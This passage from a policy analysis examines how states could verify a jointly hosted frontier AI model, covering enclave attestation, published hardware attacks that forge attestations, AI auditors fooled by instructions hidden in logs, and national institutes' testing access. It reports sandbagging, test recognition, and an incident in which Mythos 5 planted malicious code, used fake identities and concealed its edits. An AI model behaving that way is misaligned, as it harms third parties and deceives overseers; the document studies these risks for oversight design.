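The technical report, Google's announcement and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* all omit the scores and the number of prompts. Outsiders can't use them to judge how safe the model was, or whether it did worse on unseen questions than on known ones, which would have been a good argument for the procedure.

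According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. This depends on some trust in Google, because the technical report admits to three gaps:

- Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not inspect all of it, and the check against an approved list did not cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
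- Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes of the operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they need Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Each gap might be tolerable alone, but together they gave Google, which also owned the model and the cloud, a part in almost every step. AVERI could reasonably assume that a large company would not risk its reputation to steal some benchmark questions, but B could not assume this about a host that wanted to know what B's trade ministry was worried about.

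The third gap looks the easiest to close. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation, and neither owned the model or the questions. B could also run its own verification service. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that lets customers verify the separate sources of trust themselves, for the same combination of Intel processor and H100 GPU. In a test with a small Llama model, the prototype added less than 10% to the GPU's processing time for each request.

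The second gap is harder to close because B depends on what the manufacturers and cloud companies publish. The security firm CENSUS examined the same type of Google machine in *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* and found that its basic attestation and isolation worked as intended. However, the attestation included the hash of some firmware whose source code was not available, so B would have nothing to compare that hash with.

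### Larger models

Gemini Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but the model of a joint project would need many. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much enclaves slowed a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in good results, but they compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection slowed a well-configured system by 1% to 3% and a badly configured one by 30% to 40%. It slowed training by 10% to 13%.

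The GPUs calculate at full speed with or without protection, and the extra time goes into encrypted communication between the chips. Sending the GPU one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulation of a language model, each step required about 181 instructions, and sending them one by one made the protected version take 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. Software can instead record the sequence once and have the GPU replay it, which cut the slowdown to 4%.

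The eight GPUs together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Bigger models would have to run across several servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure and Trask and colleagues name as their next step. The 2024 team warned that large clusters carry an additional risk because the timing of messages between the chips may reveal something about the model.

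The host's chips may also not support enclaves. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support them in October 2025, according to the newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A host with such chips would have to run B's tests on different hardware from what it uses to serve its ministries.

### White-box tests inside an enclave

Both 2026 testers had only black-box access to the model. They sent prompts and read its answers, and the enclave hid the prompts from Google. An enclave could also let B inspect the model's activations without taking a copy of the weights.

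*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds two parts to the enclave. A standard interface lets the auditor request particular measurements of the model's internals without seeing the weights. A controlled exit limits how much data can leave, so the auditor can't rebuild the model from the measurements. The enclave hardware is ready for production, according to the paper, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

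The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tried something close to an audit that hides the weights from the tester and the tests from the owner. Alejandro Tlaie led the work, and he and Jimmy Farrell had earlier examined how to secure such tests in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the British institute that copies out activations while the model runs. The figures for the trial come from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and has a commercial interest in selling them.

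With this tool attached, the enclave made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower, compared with 6.7% in normal use. The tool has to stop at each layer to copy the activations, so the GPU can't replay a recorded sequence of instructions, and encryption delays each one. The tool is slow even without an enclave. In Tinfoil's detailed timings, a run took 0.445 seconds in normal operation outside an enclave and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long. That would be far too slow for the ministries' daily traffic, but B could easily tolerate it for an audit of a few thousand prompts.

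Pour Demain's proposed system also lets auditors change activations, compute gradients, and see which parts of the model handle an input. Auditors could change activations to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with its own models. In the trial, the tools ran inside an enclave on GLM-5.1, a model close to frontier scale. Because GLM-5.1's weights were already public, Pour Demain needed nobody's permission, so the trial didn't test whether a developer would agree to such an audit.

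Fine-tuning inside an enclave seems to be the most valuable experiment that nobody in these trials has yet run. Fine-tuning was the method that exposed the sandbagging model Cedar, and the overhead of training inside an enclave suggests that it would be feasible. B could upload a few correct solutions, train a temporary copy of the model on them and receive only the scores from before and after training. The enclave would keep B's examples from the host and the retrained weights from B. B would also no longer have to trust the host to do the training properly.

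### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Some of B's questions are about the host's records, not the model. To check for diversion, B might want to know whether the host's intelligence service used the model in March. The answer is in the host's logs, but they also contain much that B has no right to see, and a human inspector would remember what they read. An AI model inside an enclave could read the logs, answer yes or no, and then be deleted along with its copy of the logs.

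The two sides would agree in advance on the question, the AI model that acts as auditor, its exact instructions and the form of the answer. The signed plan would include all of these, so neither side could change them later. A short piece of ordinary code would let only one bit out of the enclave per check, so a weekly check would leak at most 52 bits a year even if the AI misbehaved completely. Open-source code for such an auditor already runs on commercial enclaves, but only as a prototype.

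The AI will sometimes report a violation that did not happen. The host should then have some record that explains the suspicious entry, and it could submit this record to the same enclave for a new verdict, still without showing the record to B. A dishonest host could try one excuse after another until one worked, so the enclave should keep a public count of all attempts.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. The host could hide an instruction in its logs for the AI to answer "no". Both sides will probably insist on an open model that they can examine, but then the host can practise on its own copy until it finds an instruction that works. Five models from five countries, deciding by majority, would be harder to fool. If only B knew the model, the host couldn't practise on it, but the host would worry that B had trained it to send signals through its verdicts.

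The host also chooses which logs go into the enclave, so it could leave some out. The AI couldn't tell that they were missing, and the attestation would still be valid because it would confirm only that the AI had read the file it was given. The check therefore depends on the connection between the enclave and the machines that produce the logs, which someone would have to inspect on site repeatedly.

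The same arrangement could also let the host monitor B's queries for distillation without reading them. The host could store the queries encrypted with a key that exists only in the enclave, where an AI would look for suspicious patterns over several weeks and return a verdict. Distillation would be hard to spot in any single query, so this could protect the host better than a filter that checks each query and immediately deletes it. B would have to accept the host keeping an encrypted record of its queries.

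### When the two parties are states

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip will not work together against the customer. That is usually a safe assumption between commercial partners. But if the US hosted the project, Intel, AMD and Nvidia would all be subject to its laws, and its government showed in June 2026 that it could order an AI company to cut off foreign customers immediately. A government that obtained a manufacturer's certification keys could certify a fake chip and produce perfect attestations for software that B had never approved.

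If the host were a middle power instead, B would be better off in one respect, because the host would need a foreign company's help to forge an attestation. But both would depend on the US, which might want the weights as well as B's questions.

B could ask for the same test on chips from two manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy, because a cheat would have to compromise both chips. But it also makes the secrets less safe, since a flaw in either chip would be enough to expose them. B could use both kinds of chip for questions it doesn't mind having exposed and run the sensitive ones only on chips from the manufacturer it trusts more.

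The host also has the machine in its own building. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers of current enclaves have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. This may be the most serious objection to using them here.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), describes enclaves as a significant extra layer of defence that lacks security certifications, and does not consider them sufficient on their own to secure a whole system. It wants providers to make all the software that security depends on open to remote attestation, which Google's 2026 set-up would not fully do.

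Negotiations between states would take longer too. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs, even though their partners wanted the test to succeed. States would probably need months to reach a first agreement. They should therefore approve a test package once and let B run it on every new version of the model.

The treaty should count an interrupted test as failed until the host allows a complete one. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, so a host could otherwise end a test that was going badly and blame a power failure. The treaty should also require the agreed plan to name B as a recipient every time, because the software can deliver the result to one side alone.

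### What a perfect enclave would leave open

If the manufacturers were honest and nobody could break the hardware, enclaves would settle B's doubt about *identity*, provided that its ministries' daily queries ran in an enclave as well as the tests. The overhead of 1% to 3% is low enough for the host to do this for all of B's traffic, whereas zero-knowledge proofs are practical only for a sample.

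The same step would address most of B's concern about confidentiality. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for a service of this kind, in which even the operating system of the host's machine can't read the enclave's memory. The host would still see when B's ministries sent queries and how many they sent. It might learn something from a sudden burst of queries from the trade ministry the night before a negotiation.

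For *safety*, an enclave would let B test with its real files, which would make the tests more representative and harder for the model to recognise. The enclave would hide the questions from the host's staff, but the model would still have to read them and could recognise a test, so B would also need the slower, white-box enclave tests. The number of clean tests would limit what B could conclude, as it does outside an enclave.

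A *hidden loyalty* could also survive. B could look for one without revealing which ministries or topics it suspected, and could run its monitor over the host's training data without taking a copy. But it would be using the same tools that missed many of the planted flaws in the experiments, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors also hold inside an enclave. If the host trained the next model in enclaves from the start, the attestations could show which data and code went into it. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier training run, which needs far more than one server.

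Secure enclaves would do almost nothing about *diversion* and *withholding*. An attestation describes the software on one machine. The host keeps the original weights and can load them on another machine for its intelligence service, or train a better model in a building without enclaves. An AI auditor could search the logs the host submits, but it would not detect a computer that keeps no logs.

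## Whether enclaves can be trusted when the host controls the building

The trials assumed that nobody would break the enclave. In 2025 and 2026, hardware researchers broke the enclaves that Intel and AMD build into their server processors, in one case with equipment costing less than $1,000. Most of these attacks require possession of the machine. In a joint project, the machine is in the host's building, and B distrusts the host.

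### What the researchers achieved

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, attached a device to the memory of ordinary servers and recorded the encrypted data passing to and from the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts and say a computer hobbyist could do the same.

On Intel machines, researchers recovered the key used to certify a machine's attestations, even though the machines passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. Anyone with this key can sign an attestation for any software, on any computer, without running an enclave. On AMD's newest processors, researchers recovered a secret key from a program inside the protected area, breaking the secrecy of the area's contents.

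Nvidia's GPUs produce their own attestation. Once the researchers could forge the main processor's attestation, they could pass off a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as coming from their own. Software for a language-model service then passed Nvidia's checks while running without any protection.

A second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, also needs a device fitted to the machine's memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeats.

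*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with the company's current type of enclave. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and firmware, which a host would have as the server's operator.

A Milan chip derives a separate signing key for each firmware version from one root secret. This should prevent a chip with old, flawed firmware from signing as if it were up to date. Shen and Qin recovered the root secret, so they could sign as any version. They demonstrated this only on Milan, and B could refuse attestations from that generation of chips.

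### What a forged attestation would do to B

Suppose B's health ministry wants to send its 2,000 dosage questions to an enclave. B's computer requests an attestation, and the host replies with a forged one that lists exactly the software both sides approved. The signature traces back to a genuine Intel certificate, so B's computer accepts it and sends the questions. The host can now read them, run any model and return a result that looks as well attested as an honest one.

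The host could do the same with the ministries' daily queries. It could also forge the verdict of an AI auditor meant to search its logs for diversion. If B accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, the host would need only a key taken from a single server in a laboratory, however well it guards the rest.

Protecting the attestation keys would not fully solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a financial network's secret key directly from a running enclave, without using a forged attestation. A host that did this to B's enclave could learn its secrets even though every attestation B received was genuine.

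B could use the same methods against the host. If the host sent the weights to an enclave in B's capital, B could forge the attestation and obtain the weights. So neither side can accept an enclave that the other houses alone.

These experiments show that cost would not stop a state from cheating in this way, though they are not evidence that any state has done so. Zero-knowledge proofs do not rely on the host's hardware, so they could still confirm which model produced a sample of answers, but they would not keep B's questions secret.

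### The manufacturers' reply and the state of fixes

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope, and users must make sure they trust their cloud company. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, who work for the enclave company Confidential.ai, defend this position in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). AMD's design assumes that the operator's software is hostile but that whoever houses the machine won't attack the hardware. In most data centres the same company runs the software and houses the machine, so customers must trust it not to attack the hardware even though they don't trust its software. Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to limit its protection in this way.

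This is reasonable for commercial customers, whose cloud company has its reputation to protect, but B can't rely on that with a host state.

The physical attacks have no software fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted these attacks because they varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that variation in the server version so that it could protect up to 1 TB. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

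AMD has made partial repairs. Its firmware now checks the memory for one kind of manipulation at startup, and the attestation reports whether the check ran. Battering RAM evades this check by starting the manipulation afterward. AMD's newest processors also hide encrypted memory from the operator's software, but this does not protect against a device attached to the memory itself.

AMD said no action was necessary on Milan because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed in 2021. This reply is unconvincing. AMD had addressed the old flaw with an update, and customers could check the firmware version in the attestation to see whether a machine had it, but Shen and Qin can forge that version number. They propose changes to the chip's design, which would not help processors already in use.

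### Trusting the chip maker

Even if the host never touched the hardware, B would depend on the company that made it. Asad and colleagues write that a user has to trust AMD to put no backdoor in the chip, keep its root keys safe, write firmware without exploitable flaws and issue authentic certificates. They call this "concentrated trust in one" party instead of trust in many.

Relying on the chip maker makes sense for a company that would otherwise have to trust every administrator at its cloud provider. It is risky for B if the chip maker answers to the host's government, which could order it to certify fake chips. No such case is publicly known, but B would have no technical way to detect one.

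B can't find out by examining the chips either. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping every transistor destroy the chip, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025. There is also no known method of proving that two chips are identical, so B could take a dozen apart, find nothing wrong and still not know about the one the host is using. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves for AI agreements.

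B could ask for chips from a company outside the host's jurisdiction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei and the British firm Graphcore have built or announced their own enclaves for AI chips. But a Huawei chip would only replace one government's jurisdiction with another's, and the host would probably refuse to load its weights onto it. Arm, another British company, has designed an enclave for ordinary processors, but Sakurai could find no production hardware for it in September 2026.

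### What two reports on verification concluded

Two reports published before *TEE.fail*, in November 2024 and July 2025, examine whether states could use today's enclaves to check each other. Scher and Thiergart judge that the method is "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but they doubt that existing hardware would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Nvidia says that the enclaves on its H100 chip are not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart worry even more that AI chips have had too little real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. They expect that developing a secure version would take several years if the chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

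Harack and colleagues take a similar view of the hardware. They say it is "certainly not guaranteed" that enclaves are robust enough for agreements between states, and they would add physical monitoring. They are more hopeful about the system as a whole. They think states could verify rules about the AI work done in data centres with a few years of serious effort, though not today.

They also rate agreements to pool resources as already verifiable, because international institutions usually give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the shared resources. The published plans for a joint AI project contain hardly any right to such information, so B could not count on getting it.

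Later work has made enclaves more practical but has given B less reason to trust a host's enclave. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the H100's enclaves worked only with a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid have since run a protected server with eight newer GPUs, with a 1% to 3% loss of speed. Over the same period, university researchers became able to carry out, with second-hand parts, the attack that had been feared from a well-resourced state. B should therefore not accept an attestation as evidence if the machine was under the host's sole control.

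Gloria Z is more optimistic about the longer term, because companies that sell private AI services have a financial reason to solve many of the same problems. That incentive seems likely to produce software that outsiders can audit. It is less likely to produce chips that resist tampering by their owner, since most customers are content to trust the security of the cloud company's building.

### Tying an attestation to a known machine

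An ordinary attestation shows what software is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a second security chip, which the data centre's operator certifies. The customer then knows that the enclave is in, say, one of Google's data centres. The paper treats the operator as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would not risk its reputation. This would help B if a neutral company ran the data centre, but if the host runs it, B learns only that the host has physical access to the machine.

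Sakurai's system lets any organisation vouch for a machine by signing a certificate for its processor's unique number. B's computer compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. AMD's version is in principle only for cloud companies.

B could issue these certificates itself. Its inspectors would record the processors they had seen installed, and B's computers would reject all others. A key stolen from another server would be useless, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. If the treaty required certificates from three members, the host would have to fool three teams of inspectors. Any of those members could also withdraw its certificate as soon as it became suspicious, without waiting for the chip maker.

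The scheme assumes that nobody can attack the registered machines. A host could extract a processor's key before B's inspectors arrived, so B should buy the processors itself and bring them to the site. B would also have to make sure that nobody opened the machines afterwards. A chip maker that cooperated with the host could still issue a false certificate for a registered number.

### Guarding the machines

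The members could put the servers in sealed enclosures and watch them with cameras and with sensors for sound, movement and radio signals. Harack and colleagues suggest that the equipment should also answer a coded signal every few seconds, so that a missed answer reveals an interruption. Each device would have its own key, and an attacker would have to defeat several devices at once without setting off an alarm.

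Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data even from inside an enclave, so the host and B should agree to record only totals over longer periods. AI chips also fail often, and every replacement means opening an enclosure. Either an inspector from B has to be present each time, or the members have to install spare chips in advance and leave the failed ones in place.

A determined state can attack a sealed server, but it must then leave evidence or refuse to let B inspect the server, and the treaty can treat either as a failed audit. Without the seal, the host could attack a server and return it to service the next day, and B would never know.

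B and the host could go further and guard a whole site together. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre where both sides check the building and equipment, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. A third state could provide the land. Both sides might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device if someone attacked the building.

The location is the difficult part. If the site is on the host's territory, the host can seize it by force, just as it could storm an embassy. If it is in a third country, the host has to send a copy of the weights abroad, at least during a test, which is the risk it wanted to avoid. A guarded room on the host's territory is probably easier to negotiate. The host already has the weights, so a seizure would gain it only B's questions, which B could try to wipe first. B would also know immediately that the agreement had broken down.

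Harack and colleagues think construction of such a site could start at once, but warn that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. They know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more confident. It describes buildings designed to protect a trained model from the most advanced states, with strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and mathematically verified critical components.

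RAND says this kind of centre could be built now with proven technology, but its recommended next step is detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody has built one yet. It would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit B, because a model that the host can't quietly change is easier to identify.

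But the design is meant to protect an owner from thieves, and here the owner would be the host. It would ease the host's worries about theft and might make the host more willing to allow white-box tests. To protect B as well, the members would have to design and guard the building together. They would also need joint control of the software, because guards can't stop an attack like the one on Milan. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security hardware.

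### Simple devices and a small trusted cluster

If B can't inspect an advanced chip, it could rely on simpler ones. Researchers can reliably map chips that have a single layer and larger components, so the members could design a monitoring device together and check that each copy matches the design. Harack and colleagues propose putting such devices on the network cables, where they would publish hashes of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The host could later submit the data to a jointly guarded computer, and the hashes would show whether the host had changed or omitted anything.

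Devices that monitor traffic between AI chips could help detect diversion, for which an enclave's attestation is nearly useless. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce such devices within months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to see all the traffic, and encrypted traffic would be unreadable unless the host shared the key. Neither report describes a working system, and a device can monitor only the machines it is connected to.

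Baker and colleagues also propose a small "trusted cluster", which seems to be the most useful remedy for B. B would supply, secure and operate the computers inside a room. The host would control everything around it, including the doors, the cables, the shielding against radio signals and the staff's screens. B could then be fairly sure that the computers followed its instructions, and the host could be fairly sure that the weights stayed in the room.

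On this cluster, B could rerun a random sample of the answers its ministries had received to check whether they came from the approved model. It could also fine-tune a temporary copy or study the activations. The cluster could be small. If the host served all the members with 8,000 GPUs, about eight would be enough to rerun one answer in a thousand, and one eight-GPU server can hold a very large model.

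B's GPUs would probably come from the same manufacturer as the host's, so B would still depend on that company. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding the GPUs with ordinary processors and network chips from suppliers that B trusts, and repeating some of the work on a different kind of chip to check that the results roughly agree. Fully imitating an AI chip on other hardware would cost about 10,000 times as much, so B could do this only for tiny samples of the work.

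Rerunning works best for B's own traffic, because B already knows which answers its ministries received. B has only the host's records of how the model was trained. A host might be able to invent records that pass a partial rerun, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

The cluster also doesn't keep the ministries' everyday queries secret if they run on the host's other machines. If B's traffic is small enough, the members could move the servers that handle it into a jointly guarded room as well. Otherwise B should assume that the host can read what its ministries type, and its trade ministry should use a different model to prepare for talks with the host.

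## The record of testing by national safety institutes

A jointly guarded room helps B only if B has people who know what to test in it, and few countries have such people. B's third option is to leave the testing to a safety institute. This option has the longest record, because institutes have examined dozens of commercial models since 2023. In the autumn of 2026, the most experienced institute learned how easily another country's government could interrupt its work.

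### What the institutes do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and is part of the British science ministry. Leading developers let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The institute's access has sometimes gone well beyond sending queries. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions that the public could not use, early safeguards and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute can also switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. This amounts to black-box access with fewer safeguards, plus some outside-the-box material. It does not include fine-tuning, the method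 that exposed the sandbagging model Cedar.

The time available limits what testers can do with this access. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing, in which worrying results in one tier would lead to the next.

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
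| Standard | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks, some testing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full testing by experts, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Under this plan, testing a model that caused concern at every tier would take more than a month. The British institute, AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which under the same plan is enough for little more than the light tier. AISI warns that light tests have low accuracy. In 2024 it also considered the science too immature for any outside test to certify a model as safe, so B should not expect a safety certificate.

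AISI has published reports on named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and some of its findings are unflattering. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Other results are anonymous. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute has evaluated 22 models without naming them and has published only two detailed evaluations. In 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards, testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. Anonymous results are useful to someone writing general policy, but B needs to know how one particular model did. Its treaty should therefore entitle it to the full results under the model's identifier, even if the public gets a shorter version.

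The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. CAISI can test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

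CAISI has an advantage over the British institute because the leading developers are in its own country, so no foreign government can interfere between them. But it is also closer to its own government's politics. The older agreements now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Axios reports that one director, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days, reportedly under pressure. If the host's national institute did the testing for a joint project, B would also have to worry about political changes of this kind.

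Singapore has no leading AI developer. Its institute took part in the enclave test of Gemini, a model that Google already sold to the public, and much of its other work is on methods. It has helped lead joint tests with other countries and has published advice on testing a whole AI system, including the filters and tools around the model. Such a system is closer to what B's ministries would use than the model alone.

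### The dispute over British testing

British and American testers had worked together closely before 2026. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In June 2026, the same month as the export order against Mythos and Fable, President Trump signed an executive order on new models. In it, he promised a voluntary process in which developers would share a model with the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out a licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the White House then asked OpenAI to stagger a release, although OpenAI executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet.

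Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August, officials met technology companies to finalise a security review of models before their release. The review would apply only to models that developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A joint project's model would fall into this group if the US hosted it.

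Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The company had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the news led to fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

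Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. British testers could therefore query Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers. But they could not see what the model would do with Mythos 5.1's looser safeguards, and testing it that way matters most for finding the upper limit of its abilities.

It is hard to explain why the institute missed this model. At about the same time, it tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. Ticong points out that the institute had also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations after a government review.

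On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls this the institute's second blow in a month.

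A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The administration also said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The security reason is plausible, because Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and any government would want to repair those before an ally saw them. But this reason only justifies a delay, and B would need to know how long the delay could last.

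On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, which had not immediately replied to questions. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

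### What consent from the host is worth

The dispute lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. In that time the institute missed one important model and apparently three more. A request from the White House seems to have been enough, without a law or a court order. The companies had little reason to refuse after seeing in June what an export order could do to them.

The UK is a close ally of the US, and Bloomberg describes the UK's institute as the best-funded government AI body in the world. A smaller member with a newer institute could hardly expect better treatment from a reluctant host. Unlike the British, B would have a treaty, so it could at least call such a request a breach. The host would probably still argue that national security entitles it to go first.

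The treaty should therefore set the order of testing. The simplest rule would let the host's testers and the members' testers start on the same day. If the host insists on going first, its review should end after a fixed number of days, and the new version should not be released until the members have had the same number of days to test it. Otherwise a 30-day review by the American host could use up a 30-day testing window, and the members' testers would start on the day of release.

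B can also refuse to move its ministries to a version that nobody has tested on its behalf. This works only if the host keeps the previous version running, so the treaty should require that too.

### How Europe got access to Mythos

Other allies had less access than the British at first. Only a few countries could evaluate Mythos, and EU institutions openly demanded to join them. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration before NATO's July meeting in Ankara. The US government had alternated between export controls and wider access for allies, and the official agenda barely covered the subject.

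The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually negotiated access to Mythos 5. An EU spokesman announced on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Approved partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, and Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1 nine days before the announcement. ENISA had less difficulty getting access to recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

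By then the European Commission could demand a model for evaluation under the AI Act, but it still credited its access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Negotiation may well have been quicker than a legal fight, but the EU negotiates on behalf of a very large market. A single member of a joint project would have much less to offer, so members without the weights should bargain for audit rights together, before they commit their money and chips.

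### When a tested model attacked a real project

An incident at the British institute could give the host a better reason to hesitate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July 2026. The data was going through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

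In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

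AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. But the activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI was not monitoring the runs as they happened. It had also made the task harder by mistake. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

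The testers had given Mythos 5 its internet connection, so it did not break out of anything. The same could happen in a joint project even if the weights never left the host. Whoever runs a test decides which tools and networks the model can reach, so a tester with only remote access can still let it attack a hospital in a third country.

B would therefore take on a duty to keep its tests from causing harm, along with the right to run them. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The institute is adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A state setting up its first institute would need all these safeguards before its first dangerous test, and a host could reasonably ask to see them.

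One tester's accident can also cause other testers to lose access. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident, according to Ticong. The incident may also have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1 five weeks later, although the White House official gave other reasons. To stop a host from using one accident to end all testing, the treaty should limit any pause to the kind of test that went wrong and set a date for that testing to resume.

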